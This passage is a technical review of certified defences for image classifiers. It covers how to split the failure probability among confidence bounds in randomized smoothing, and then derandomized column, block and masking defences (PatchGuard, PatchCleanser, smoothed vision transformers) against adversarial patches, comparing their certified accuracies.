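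Voráček divided α between two bounds, one for the winner and one for the runner-up, and found that the exact division made no significant difference. Delattre and colleagues dispute that a two-way division is valid when the sample itself determines which class is the runner-up. Their objection hardly affects the comparison, because dividing α among all ten classes would make each bound only about a tenth wider than dividing it between two, far too little to account for a 22% difference.

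Delattre and colleagues compared the two approaches on 500 ImageNet images, with σ = 0.5, 10,000 copies and α = 0.001. They report that bounding all 1,000 classes worked well against large attacks, and that the single majority-class bound worked well against small ones. The first result makes sense for images with a strong winner and scattered rivals. If the winner has 90% of the votes and no rival has more than 1%, exact vote shares give a distance of 0.90 under the full formula and 0.64 under the majority-class bound. The order has to reverse for a unanimous vote, which gives the largest certificate, because dividing α among 1,000 classes lowers that certificate from 1.60 to 1.50.

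The single bound's advantage against small attacks is harder to explain. A clear lead would be enough against a small attack, so requiring a majority should be hardest to justify there. The advantage could arise if nearly all the borderline images had votes split closely between two classes, so that the slightly tighter single bound determined the outcome.

The majority-class condition is still the usual choice. Voráček uses it in his main experiments because it is the convention in the field, and puts the runner-up comparison in an appendix. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) also derives its main certificates for a winner with more than half the votes and puts the tighter multi-class version in an appendix.

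### Where the loss is largest

The loss is r/2, so it is at most half of the vote share that the winning class does not receive. It is therefore close to zero when the vote is nearly unanimous, however the remaining votes are split. On ImageNet with 1,000 retained pixels, Levine and Feizi's median certificate among correctly classified images was 33 pixels. A certificate of that size requires a vote share above 98.5%, so for half of these images the majority-class condition reduces the certificate by less than one pixel, despite the 1,000 classes.

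The number of classes matters mainly because votes can be spread over more of them. If the votes that don't go to the top class are split evenly among the other C − 1 classes, a fraction (C − 2)/(C − 1) of them falls outside the top two. This fraction is zero for two classes, one half for three and eight ninths for ten, so going from ten classes to 1,000 adds little to the worst case. In practice, a larger set of labels probably also contains more classes that look alike, which would lower the top class's share and divide the rest among more classes.

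Strong noise has a more direct effect because it makes the base classifier less certain. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, CERTIFY returned the right label with a majority for 77% of images at σ = 0.25 and for 47% at σ = 1, the noise level used in Voráček's comparison. Delattre and colleagues expect the runner-up formula to help most at high noise levels, where the votes are more spread out.

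In ablation, retaining fewer pixels is analogous to adding stronger noise, and it can severely weaken the certificates. With 15 retained pixels, Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier labelled 86.09% of MNIST digits correctly, but its median certificate was 0 pixels. Fewer than half of the digits therefore had a certificate against even one altered pixel, although at this setting such a certificate requires a vote share of only 0.519. This means that more than 36% of the test digits were labelled correctly but had no certificate against a one-pixel change.

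The plurality condition could have certified many of these digits. If a digit has 50% of its votes on the right class and 15% on the runner-up, it can be certified from exact vote shares against 9 altered pixels, because altering one pixel affects less than 2% of the copies. The published figures don't include the runner-up's share, so the number of digits with votes like that is unknown. Levine and Feizi used certificates that require a majority when they picked 45 as the best number of pixels to retain. That requirement penalises lower settings most, so the best setting might well be lower under the plurality condition.

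### Copies that abstain or vote twice

A base classifier may also abstain when a copy shows too little of the image. On MNIST, a narrow strip from the edge of a digit is often all black. A classifier that cannot abstain assigns such strips to an arbitrary class, and if it assigns them all to the same one, a competing class gains votes from copies that contain no information.

When a copy abstains, no rival class gets its vote, but the majority-class condition still treats it as a possible vote for one rival, like every other copy that didn't vote for the winner. Suppose 40% of copies vote for the winner, 5% vote for the runner-up and 55% abstain. The winner leads by 0.35, so the plurality condition certifies any Δ below 0.175, while the majority-class condition certifies nothing. Levine and Feizi allowed abstentions in their patch defence only after dropping the majority-class condition.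 On MNIST, certified accuracy more than doubled with their rule for when the classifier should vote.

The same rule lets the base classifier vote for several classes at once when the evidence for each is strong. The shares can then add up to more than 1, which makes the majority-class condition invalid. Suppose the winner has 90% of the copies, the runner-up has 85%, and the attack has Δ = 0.30. The winner's share is above 1/2 + Δ = 0.80, so the majority-class condition is met, but the attack could reduce the winner to 60% and raise the runner-up to 100%. The plurality condition correctly fails here because the lead is only 0.05. When such votes are sampled, the certificate needs a separate upper bound on the rivals' shares, because subtracting the winner's share from 1 no longer gives one.

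## Bounding the runner-up without a bound for every class

The usual way to test the plurality condition on sampled votes gives each class its own part of α. Voráček argues in an appendix that it is enough to bound the winner's share and the share of the rival with the most sampled votes. Delattre and colleagues call splitting α between only these two bounds an error. If Voráček is right, the number of classes no longer affects the estimation error, and testing the plurality condition adds hardly more error than testing the majority-class condition.

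### A proof with two bounds

Voráček gives the argument in a few sentences. A full proof needs one assumption, that the experimenter picks the candidate class A using an earlier, independent sample, as CERTIFY does.

The procedure draws n fresh copies and counts the votes. L is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on A's share, with failure probability α/2. The most-observed rival is the class other than A with the most votes in this sample, and U is the upper bound computed from its count, also with failure probability α/2.

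1. Among the classes other than A, let B be the one with the largest true vote share, breaking any tie by a fixed rule. B depends only on the image and the base classifier. Nobody knows which class it is, but it is the same class in every sample.
2. An upper bound computed from B's own count would fall below B's true share with probability at most α/2, because the choice of B does not depend on the votes.
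3. The most-observed rival has at least as many votes as B, and the Clopper-Pearson upper bound rises with the count. U is therefore at least as high as the bound from B's own count, so it also falls below p_B with probability at most α/2.
4. L exceeds p_A with probability at most α/2. By the union bound over these two possible failures, L ≤ p_A and U ≥ p_B both hold with probability at least 1 − α.

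When both bounds hold, L − U > 2Δ implies p_A − p_B > 2Δ. No other rival has a larger share than B, so the plurality condition holds for every rival. L and U can also go into the Gaussian formula.

The sample may well pick the wrong class as runner-up, but that only raises U, so the certificate is smaller but still valid. Voráček explains this by saying that a class with more votes has a wider confidence interval. That isn't always true, since intervals narrow again as a share rises above one half, but the proof only needs the interval's upper end to rise with the number of votes.

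The guarantee also holds if the guess at A is wrong. B is then the true leader, so any certificate for A is false, and the proof limits the chance of issuing one to α. The proof doesn't assume that the vote shares add up to 1, so it also covers base classifiers that abstain or vote for several classes at once.

The argument also holds for confidence sequences, which let the experimenter stop sampling at any time. Voráček suggests running one sequence for the winner and one for the rivals. The most-observed rival may change as votes arrive, but at every step it has at least as many votes as B, so its upper bound is at least as high as B's.

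### Why the number of classes drops out

Statisticians call a test with this structure an intersection-union test. Roger Berger applied the idea to acceptance sampling in 1982. A standard example is a buyer who accepts upholstery fabric only if it passes both a strength test and a flammability test. Suppose each test wrongly passes bad fabric at most 5% of the time. The buyer can accept fabric that burns too easily only if the flammability test wrongly passes it, so the chance of accepting such fabric is at most 5%, however many other tests the buyer adds.

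A plurality certificate works the same way. Each rival is tested to see whether A leads it by more than 2Δ, and the certificate is issued only if every test passes. If the certificate would be false, at least one rival is too close, so the certificate can be issued only if the test against that rival wrongly passes. Each test can therefore use the full α, regardless of the number of classes. The union bound suits cases where an error in any one test is enough to cause a false result.

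Voráček divides α by two because his test against a single rival uses two bounds. For ablation, one bound can do the job. Pick a rival and score each copy +1 if it votes for A, −1 if it votes for the rival and 0 otherwise. The average score estimates A's lead directly. By Hoeffding's inequality, for scores between −1 and 1, the error in the lead is

2√(ln(1/α) / 2n).

The lead must exceed 2Δ, so allowing for error in the estimated lead lowers the largest certifiable Δ by half that error. This reduction equals the Hoeffding error for a bound on one class. The top class's observed lead is smallest over the most-observed rival, so the experimenter only needs to check that rival.

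Under Hoeffding's inequality, the plurality condition never gives a smaller certificate than the majority-class condition. When votes are nearly unanimous, however, a Clopper-Pearson bound on the winner alone can give a larger certificate. Clopper-Pearson does not apply to a score with three values, but betting methods for bounded variables do.

The table shows how much each approach takes off the largest certifiable Δ, using Hoeffding's inequality with 10,000 copies and α = 0.001.

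| Approach | α for each bound | Error |
|---|---|---|
| One bound on the lead | α | 0.0186 |
| One bound on the winner, one on the rival | α/2 | 0.0195 |
| Bounds on 10 classes | α/10 | 0.0215 |
| Bounds on 1,000 classes | α/1,000 | 0.0263 |

Using two bounds therefore avoids most of the reduction in certificate size that the full correction causes. The gain is negligible on MNIST but about half a pixel at the median ImageNet certificate.

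### Rank verification in PREDICT

Cohen and colleagues' PREDICT already uses a test that does not depend on the number of classes. It keeps only the votes for the two classes with the most votes. If those two classes were equally likely, each remaining vote would be like a fair coin toss. PREDICT returns the leader if fair tosses would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, with probability at most α. Otherwise it abstains.

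Suppose 60 of 100 copies vote for one class, 30 for another and 10 for others. The chance that 90 fair coin tosses split at least as unevenly as 60 to 30 is about 0.002, which is above α = 0.001, so PREDICT abstains. The result doesn't depend on how many other classes there are or how the remaining 10 votes are divided among them.

PREDICT picks the top two classes from the same votes that it tests, which would normally call for a correction. Cohen and colleagues instead rely on a theorem that Hung and Fithian proved in 2019 about rank verification, the problem of confirming that the leader in a sample is the true leader. The theorem shows that when the sample has the wrong leader, the test passes with probability at most α. PREDICT returns a wrong class only if the sample has the wrong leader and the test passes, so the probability of this error is also at most α.

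Part of the reason is the same as in Voráček's argument. If the wrong class leads in the sample, the true leader has at most as many votes as the second-place class, so the sample leader's margin over the true leader is at least as large as its margin over second place. The theorem also addresses the harder problem that any of the other classes might have come out ahead by luck.

The theorem shows that choosing classes from the votes under test doesn't always require a correction for every class. It does not prove Voráček's claim, because PREDICT establishes only that the lead is above zero, but a certificate needs a lead above 2Δ.

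### What the objection establishes

In 2025, Delattre and colleagues published their objection to Voráček's paper and an earlier one he wrote with Matthias Hein at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning. They write that dividing α by two relies on an assumption about how the class counts depend on one another, and that a multinomial counterexample shows the resulting coverage is wrong. A multinomial distribution describes the counts when each copy votes for exactly one class.

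The first complaint does not affect the proof above, because the union bound in step 4 holds regardless of how the counts depend on one another. Whether the second affects it depends on what the counterexample tests. Delattre and colleagues describe the counterexample as code that computes the probability of an event under a multinomial distribution, but they don't specify the event. They compare bounds that each use α/k, where k is the number of comparisons, with bounds that each use the undivided α. They don't mention bounds at α/2 in this description, although they call α/2 erroneous in the appendix's heading.

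The event is probably that all the confidence intervals are correct at once, since the paper discusses the chance of at least one error in a family of tests. For that event, α/2 is indeed too lenient. Suppose ten classes each have a true share of 10%, and we compute an upper bound for each class from 100 copies at α/2 = 0.025. A class's bound falls below 10% if the class gets four votes or fewer, which happens with probability 2.4%. At least one of the ten bounds fails in more than a fifth of samples.

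However, the certificate uses only the bound for the rival with the most votes. In this example, that bound fails only if all nine rivals get four votes or fewer, which would leave at least 64 of the 100 votes for a class with a true share of 10%. This practically never happens. Bounds fail for classes that get unusually few votes, and the certificate doesn't use those bounds when another rival has more votes. The worst case is a single runner-up far ahead of the other rivals, and even then the chance of failure is at most α/2.

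A different gap arises if the winner is chosen from the same sample used to compute the bounds. The two-bound proof does not cover this case, because step 4 assumes that A does not depend on the votes. Delattre and colleagues choose the winner this way in their version of the full correction, where they compute an interval for every class and take the class with the highest lower bound. This is safe when α is divided among all the classes.

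In the ten-class example, the class that leads the sample gets 17 or more votes about a fifth of the time. With 17 votes, its lower bound at 0.025 is 10.2%, which is above its true share. This still does not produce a false certificate, because the other nine classes share the remaining 83 votes. At least one of them therefore has 10 or more votes, which gives an upper bound of at least 17.6%, well above the leading class's lower bound.

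Coverage can therefore fail without any false certificate, but one example cannot show that coverage failures never produce one. The simplest remedy is to choose the winner from a separate sample, as CERTIFY does. With that sample, Voráček's division of α is valid. Delattre and colleagues are right that this division does not make all the intervals correct at once, but a certificate does not require that.

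### Grouping rare classes into buckets

Delattre and colleagues also propose the class partitioning method, which avoids computing 1,000 separate bounds. It uses one sample to sort the classes into a few buckets and a second sample to compute the bounds.

1. Draw an initial sample of copies (100 in their experiments) and count the votes.
2. Take the class with the most votes as the candidate. The class in second place gets its own bucket, and all the remaining classes go into one shared bucket.
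3. If the shared bucket has more votes than the second-place class, move its largest class into a bucket of its own. Repeat until the shared bucket has no more votes than the second-place class.
4. Draw a larger, independent sample and count the votes for the candidate and for each bucket.
5. Divide α equally among the candidate and the buckets. Compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for each bucket.
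6. Compute the certificate from the candidate's lower bound and the highest of the upper bounds.

Suppose the candidate gets 60 of the initial votes, the second class gets 12, the next three get 9, 7 and 5, and the remaining 7 are scattered over other classes. The shared bucket starts with 28 votes. Moving out the class with 9 leaves 19, which is still more than 12. Moving out the class with 7 leaves 12, so the method stops. There are now four buckets plus the candidate, so each bound gets α/5 instead of α/1,000.

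No class in the shared bucket can have a larger share than the whole bucket, so an upper bound on the bucket covers all of them. A poor grouping can make the certificate smaller but not invalid, because the second sample is independent of the first. Putting every rival into one bucket is in effect the majority-class condition, and giving every class its own bucket brings back the full correction. Step 3 is meant to produce a grouping between these two, with a shared bucket small enough that its bound should not be much higher than the runner-up's.

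Delattre and colleagues compared the method with the full correction and the majority-class bound on ImageNet, using 10,000 copies, α = 0.001 and a ResNet-50, a common image network, as the base classifier. The method typically ended with three to five groups, counting the candidate as one, and needed no more runs of the network than the alternatives.

On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, the best method depended on the noise level. With strong noise and scattered votes, the full correction beat the single majority-class bound, and class partitioning did about as well as the full correction. With weak noise and more concentrated votes, the single bound did better, and class partitioning stayed close to it. In intermediate cases, class partitioning beat both, with slightly larger gains on ImageNet, as one would expect with its 1,000 classes.

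Two calculated cases show where this pattern comes from. One is a scattered vote with the same proportions as the example above, and the other is a unanimous vote. Both use 10,000 copies, 1,000 classes, σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Method | Certified distance, scattered vote | Certified distance, unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-class bound | 0.11 | 1.60 |
| Winner and most-observed rival | 0.33 | 1.59 |
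| Class partitioning | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Bounds on all classes | 0.32 | 1.50 |

Class partitioning and Voráček's pair of bounds both avoid the worst result in each column. Delattre and colleagues left that pair out of their comparison, presumably because they considered it invalid. But their method picks the candidate from an independent first sample, which is the assumption the two-bound proof requires.

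On the same votes, the two-bound certificate is at least as large as the one from class partitioning. Every rival either has its own bucket or belongs to the shared one, so the fullest bucket has at least as many votes as the most-observed rival. Class partitioning also gives each bound at most α/3, while the two-bound method gives each α/2. Its lower bound on the winner is therefore no higher than the two-bound method's, and its upper bound on the rivals is no lower. The differences are small, as the table shows. The two-bound method is also simpler, because it uses the first sample only to choose the winner.

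### Bounding the lead from the joint counts

Researchers have not settled on one rule for dividing α. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (Liang, 2025) divides it among all the classes in a general algorithm, but gives α/2 to each of two bounds in the formula for Clopper-Pearson intervals. The paper's main proposal avoids the division by bounding the top class's lead over the runner-up in a single step.

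Liang's method groups the counts into votes for the winner, the runner-up and all other classes. For each possible value of the true lead, it searches for the vote shares that make a sample like the observed one most likely without exceeding that lead. If the probability of an observed lead this large is still below α under those shares, the method rejects that value as too small. A binary search then finds the lower bound on the lead. Each step of the search requires solving an optimisation problem, whereas a Clopper-Pearson bound takes one function call.

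The method assumes that the two leading classes in the sample are also the true top two. If the winner is chosen using a separate sample, the intersection-union argument makes this assumption unnecessary. This works because the bound rises with the observed lead, and the winner's observed lead over the true runner-up is at least as large as its lead over the most-observed rival.

For the Gaussian certificate, Liang replaces Φ⁻¹ with a polynomial approximation to keep the optimisation solvable. If the winner appears to have less than half the votes, the method reverts to separate bounds with α divided among them, which limits its value for images that the majority-class condition cannot certify.

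On CIFAR-10, Liang reports small gains over separate bounds for most attack sizes. Certified accuracy rose from 77.4% to 78.0% at the smallest size tested and from 58.2% to 61.4% at size 2.5. The two methods converged as the sample grew, which makes sense because dividing α loosens the bounds less when the estimation error is smaller.

The results at larger sizes are hard to accept. Separate bounds certified nothing from size 3.0 upwards, while Liang reports 53.8% at every size from 3.0 to 4.5. Leaving α undivided cannot extend certificates that far. For a unanimous vote of 100 copies, using all of α = 0.001 instead of a tenth of it raises the largest provable Gaussian distance by about 11%, and by less with larger samples.

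## Evaluating every copy: block and column smoothing against patches

Confidence bounds are necessary only when there are too many copies to classify them all. Levine and Feizi's 2020 defence against patch attacks keeps one contiguous region of the image in each copy instead of scattered pixels. A CIFAR-10 image then has only 32 or 1,024 copies, depending on the shape of the region, so the defence classifies every one. The vote shares are therefore exact, and the certificates have no failure probability.

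### Retaining one block or one column

Block smoothing retains a square of s by s pixels and ablates the rest of the image. An image h pixels high and w pixels wide has hw ablated copies, one for each position of the square. Column smoothing retains a band s pixels wide that runs the full height of the image, so there are only w copies. A square or band that extends past the edge of the image wraps around to the opposite side, so a given patch is at least partly visible in the same number of copies wherever it lies.

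Suppose a patch is m pixels wide and starts at column i. A band of width s meets it if the band starts anywhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1. That makes m + s − 1 bands out of w, so

Δ = (m + s − 1) / w.

For blocks, the same count applies both across and down, so Δ = (m + s − 1)² / hw.

Levine and Feizi illustrate the advantage of blocks with an 8 by 8 image and a 3 by 3 patch. If each copy retains four scattered pixels, the probability that at least one falls in the patch is Δ = 1 − C(55, 4)/C(64, 4) ≈ 0.463. If the four pixels form a 2 by 2 block, only 16 of the 64 possible blocks overlap the patch, so Δ is 0.25.

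A lower Δ makes it possible to show the base classifier more of the image. The table gives the best certified accuracy that Levine and Feizi found for each scheme against 5 by 5 patches on CIFAR-10, with Δ calculated from the formulas.

| Retained region | Pixels retained | Copies | Δ | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 25 | C(1024, 25) | 0.465 | 13.28% |
| Block, s = 12 | 144 | 1,024 | 0.25 | 56.08% |
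| Column, s = 4 | 128 | 32 | 0.25 | 58.08% |

Sampling and the majority-class condition also lowered the figure for scattered pixels, but exact votes could not have made that scheme work. With 50 scattered pixels, Δ is already 0.72, so even a unanimous vote certifies nothing.

Columns did only slightly better than blocks on CIFAR-10. The gap was wider on MNIST, where columns reached 53.22% and blocks 44.04%, even though the best columns retained fewer pixels (56 against 64). The base classifier did better on columns, probably because a column through a digit crosses it from top to bottom, while a block may contain only a fragment of a stroke. Horizontal bands reached 45.32%.

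### The column certificate

Let n_c(x) be the number of bands of image x that the base classifier assigns to class c. Every class has an index number, and if two classes tie for the most votes, the smoothed classifier returns the one with the lower number. Levine and Feizi's theorem guarantees that the label stays c under every m by m patch attack if

n_c(x) ≥ max over c′ ≠ c of [n_c′(x) + 1{c > c′}] + 2(m + s − 1),

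where 1{c > c′} equals 1 if c has a higher number than c′ and 0 otherwise.

The proof takes three steps.

1. The patch meets at most m + s − 1 bands, and as with scattered pixels, only the votes of those bands can change.
2. Each class therefore gains or loses at most m + s − 1 votes, and c's lead over any rival shrinks by at most 2(m + s − 1).
3. If the condition holds, c still leads every lower-numbered rival by at least one vote and is at least level with every higher-numbered rival. Since c wins ties against higher-numbered rivals, the smoothed classifier returns c.

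For blocks, (m + s − 1)² replaces m + s − 1. Apart from the treatment of ties, the theorem is the plurality condition multiplied by the number of copies. (A later restatement in the paper omits the winner's share from the condition, which is a misprint.)

For a CIFAR-10 image with w = 32 and bands of width s = 4, a patch of width m = 5 meets 8 bands. A lead of 17 votes is therefore always enough, and a lead of 16 is enough if the winner wins the tie. If 22 bands vote for the winner, 5 for the runner-up and 5 for other classes, the lead is 17 and the theorem certifies the image. In the worst case, the attack changes 8 votes from the winner to the runner-up, and the winner still leads by 14 votes to 13. The majority-class condition would not certify this image, because it requires more than 1/2 + 8/32 of the votes, or at least 25 of the 32.

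The same 32 votes give certificates for other patch sizes, because only m changes in the formula. A unanimous vote certifies any class against patches up to 12 by 12. Levine and Feizi found that the best band width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained model can be used for a range of patch sizes.

### Votes for no class or for several

The proof also holds when a band abstains or votes for several classes, as long as it gives each class at most one vote. Under Levine and Feizi's rule, a band votes for every class whose score exceeds a threshold θ. The scores are probabilities that add up to 1, so at θ = 0.3 a band can vote for at most three classes. It abstains if no score exceeds 0.3.

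Voting for several classes is meant for datasets with many similar classes. Suppose the classifier sees one band of a dog photograph and gives a wrong breed a score of 0.40 and the correct breed 0.35. If only the top class gets a vote, the correct breed falls one vote further behind the wrong one. With a threshold of θ = 0.3, both breeds get a vote and the gap stays the same. If the classifier confuses the dog with different breeds on other bands, the correct breed can still gain a large lead.

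With exact counts, these choices add no estimation error, because the rival classes' shares don't need to be bounded. They do add a threshold, θ, to tune. On 1,000 ImageNet validation images, certified accuracy was 12.0% at θ = 0.1, 14.5% at 0.2 and 12.3% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, thresholding made little difference.

### Using the position of each vote

The theorem uses only the total votes for each class, so it has to assume the worst case, in which every band the patch touches voted for the winner. Evaluating every band also shows how each one voted, and *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) uses that information to certify more images.

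They give an example with eleven adjacent windows whose votes are C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, W, C, C, where C is the correct class and W a wrong one. A patch can change any three adjacent votes. The correct class leads 8 to 3, and this lead of 5 is less than the 6 that the theorem requires based on vote totals. But every run of three adjacent windows contains one vote for W, so the attacker can convert only two votes. The correct class still leads 6 to 5, so no patch can change the label.

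In general, the position-aware test goes through every possible patch position. For each one, it counts the votes in the bands that the patch does not meet. It certifies the image if, at every position, the winner's count exceeds every rival's count by more than the number of bands that the patch meets. An attack at a given position reduces the winner's lead by

(bands met) + (winner's votes in them) − (rival's votes in them).

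This equals twice the number of bands the patch meets only if all of those bands voted for the winner. Otherwise it is smaller, so the position-aware test certifies every image that the test on totals certifies, and some others.

The test needs no further runs of the network. It is practical because a patch has few possible positions, and each position affects a known set of bands. A sparse attack on 8 MNIST pixels could use any of C(784, 8) pixel sets, far too many to check one by one.

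PatchGuard also changes how the classifier counts votes. For each class, it finds the run of adjacent windows with the most evidence for that class, deletes that run, and adds up the rest. The run is as long as the largest group of windows a patch can affect. If an attacker fills the patch with evidence for a wrong class, the deletion removes at least as much evidence as the patch added, so that class ends up with no more than it had outside the patch. The correct class loses its evidence inside the patch and also its strongest remaining run. The image is certifiable if the correct class's remaining evidence still matches or exceeds every other class's total.

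On CIFAR-10 with column smoothing, PatchGuard raised certified accuracy against 5 by 5 patches from 56.2% to 56.8% using votes, and to 57.7% using the base classifier's confidence scores. The larger gain on ImageNet came mainly from replacing the base classifier with BagNet, a network in which each output depends on a small square of the image. A single pass through BagNet produces all the local predictions, so PatchGuard took 16.6 milliseconds per image with BagNet and 404.4 with column smoothing.

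The deletion rule requires a patch size in advance. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021) point out in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* that a PatchGuard model set up for one patch size certifies nothing against larger patches.

### The results in 2020

Levine and Feizi compared column smoothing with the first certified patch defence, which Chiang and colleagues had published earlier that year. That defence used interval bound propagation, which takes the range of values each pixel could have under attack and computes the resulting range at every layer of the network. The ranges widen from layer to layer, and the method required too much computation for ImageNet.

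| Dataset and patch | Interval bounds, certified (clean) | Column smoothing, certified (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 5 by 5 | 60.4% (92.0%) | 52.44% (96.54%) |
| CIFAR-10, 5 by 5 | 30.3% (47.8%) | 57.58% (83.82%) |
| ImageNet, 42 by 42 | not available | 13.9% (44.6%) |

Column smoothing nearly doubled certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, and training took 2.5 hours on one graphics card instead of 15.4. It did worse on MNIST. Its certified accuracy on ImageNet was low, but almost equal to the roughly 14% accuracy that the leading uncertified defence of the time kept under a strong attack with patches of the same size. Column smoothing guaranteed its accuracy against every possible patch of that size.

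The guarantee applies only to patches, because an attacker who faintly changes the whole image alters every band. Levine and Feizi tried such an attack on CIFAR-10 and found their model somewhat less accurate under it than an undefended one.

### Smoothed vision transformers

Column smoothing depends on how well the base classifier recognises an object from a narrow strip. Levine and Feizi used convolutional networks, which combine neighbouring pixels first and distant ones only in later layers, so they process a large blank area along with the strip. Salman and colleagues replaced them with vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares called tokens and let every token exchange information with every other at each layer.

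A transformer can also skip the tokens that contain no retained pixels, which barely changes its predictions. With tokens of 16 by 16 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has 196 tokens, and a band 19 pixels wide overlaps only 28 or 42 of them.

Salman and colleagues tested patches of 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of an ImageNet image. The times are for classifying 1,024 images.

| Base classifier | Band width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time |
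|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 s |
| ViT-S (small transformer) | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 s |
| ViT-B (larger transformer) | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 s |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 s |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 s |

ResNet-50 and ViT-S are similar in size, so the 13-point difference between them is a fair measure of what the transformer adds. Better training also helped. The same kind of ResNet reached 14.0% with Levine and Feizi's original method, and Salman and colleagues got 18.3%, partly by stopping training at a better point.

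Doubling the band width improved clean accuracy by four points while barely reducing certified accuracy. Wider bands overlap the patch more often, so the lead required for certification rises from just over 100 of the 224 votes to just over 136. The base classifier labels wider bands more accurately, which largely offsets the higher requirement.

Using only every tenth band reduced the time tenfold and the certified accuracy by 1.4 points. The method is still exact because it defines the smoothed classifier over this smaller set of bands and evaluates all of them. An undefended ViT-B takes 0.95 seconds for the same images and is 81.8% accurate.

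On CIFAR-10, ViT-B reached 90.8% clean and 67.6% certified accuracy. Salman and colleagues give the patch size as 4 by 4, but the earlier results they compare against are for 5 by 5 patches, so the actual size is uncertain.

*Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied position-aware counting to ViT-B with the same band width and certified 41.0% of ImageNet images against 2% patches. Adding PatchGuard's deletion rule raised this to 43.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 70.3% to 68.9%. The two groups trained their networks separately, so position-aware counting may explain only part of the improvement from 38.3% to 41.0%.

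### Hiding the patch instead of most of the image

PatchCleanser (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) reverses the approach by hiding a small part of the image in each copy and keeping the rest. It uses a set of masks such that every possible patch lies entirely inside at least one mask. It certifies an image if the network gives the correct label under each mask alone and under each pair of masks.

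To classify an image that may contain a patch, PatchCleanser first applies each mask alone. If a masked copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, PatchCleanser adds a second mask to that copy, trying each mask in turn. It switches to the copy's label only if no second mask changes that label.

This recovers the correct label for every certified image. Some mask hides the whole patch, and every copy with that mask is identical to a copy of the clean image and gets the correct label. A wrong label cannot pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label.

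The network receives nearly the whole image, so accuracy is much higher than with column smoothing. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that PatchCleanser has 83.9% clean accuracy on ImageNet and 62.1% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Column smoothing, ResNet-50, 2020 method | 44.4% | 14.0% |
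| PatchGuard with BagNet | 54.6% | 26.0% |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| Column smoothing, ViT-B, with position-aware counting and deletion | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| PatchCleanser, ViT-B | 83.9% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, PatchCleanser with ViT-B certifies 89.1% of images against patches covering 2.4% of the image, with 98.7% clean accuracy.

Certification requires a lot of computation because the number of masked copies grows with the square of the number of masks. With 36 masks, there are 36 copies with one mask and 630 with a pair of masks, so the network runs 666 times on nearly complete images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) reports this total for its experiments, which used 2,000 of the 12,630 test images.

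Those experiments also show how much PatchCleanser depends on how well the network classifies masked images. With two ordinarily trained networks, it certified 1.7% and 4.8% of traffic signs against 2.4% patches. One wrong label among the 666 copies prevents a certificate, and the networks often misread masked signs. Training them on masked images raised the figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Column smoothing with ViT-B and position-aware counting certified 30.1% on the same dataset in the 2025 tests by Zhou and colleagues.

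*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats PatchCleanser as the state of the art and reports a higher figure, 75.5% on ImageNet, using a single round of masks. The masks cover every patch position exactly six times. If the masked copies disagree, the rule printed in the paper returns a class with exactly six votes, or the majority class if no class has exactly six.

This rule does not guarantee the correct label. The six copies that hide the patch vote for the correct class, but a certificate must hold even if the attacker controls all the others. The attacker can make one of those vote for the correct class too, bringing its total to seven, and make the rest vote for a single wrong class. No class then has exactly six votes, and the rule returns the wrong class. The 75.5% is therefore not comparable to PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

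### What vote counts can still certify

Some applications show users several likely labels instead of one. PatchCleanser cannot certify these lists because its proof depends on every copy agreeing, but methods that count votes can. Zhou and colleagues give an example with 17 copies, of which 9 vote for panda, 4 for dog and 4 for cat. A patch can change three votes, so panda keeps at least 6.

Earlier methods compared panda with each rival separately. Dog and cat could each reach 7 votes, so these methods guaranteed panda only a place in the top three. But the attacker has only three votes to give out in total, and bringing both rivals level with panda takes four, so panda must stay in the top two. On ImageNet with 2% patches, counting the votes jointly guaranteed that the correct label stayed in the top five for 66.4% of images, compared with 52.1% for separate comparisons of the same votes.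 For a single label, the two methods give the same result.

Vote counts can also certify an image that already contains a patch. Suppose a deployed classifier certifies an image's label against every patch of a given size. If an attacker made that image by adding one such patch, the original differs from it only within the patch, so the certificate guarantees that the classifier gives the original the same label.

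PatchCleanser cannot certify an image whose label the patch has changed, because its certificate requires every masked copy to agree with the unmasked image, and the mask that hides the patch restores the original label. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues solve this problem by using up to four masks at once, with different tests for clean and patched images. They report 35.1% certified accuracy on patched ImageNet images for patches 16 pixels wide, where an earlier masking defence, PatchCURE, fails completely. But the extra masks greatly increase the number of copies to evaluate. A set of 36 masks gives 66,711 different copies with up to four masks each, while column smoothing needs 224.

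## How much derandomizing gained, and why

Levine and Feizi provide the most direct evidence of how much exact votes help, because they ran column smoothing with both exact and sampled votes. The sampled version used CERTIFY with the majority-class condition and the same settings as for randomized ablation (1,000 and 10,000 copies, α = 0.05). The exact version classified each band once and used the plurality condition. They evaluated both versions on 5,000 validation images against 5 by 5 patches. The table gives each version's best result over all band widths.

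| Votes | Condition | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled, top class only | Majority-class | 50.38% | 16.32% |
| Exact, top class only | Plurality | 57.36% | 22.20% |
| Exact, every class above a threshold θ | Plurality | 58.08% | 53.22% |

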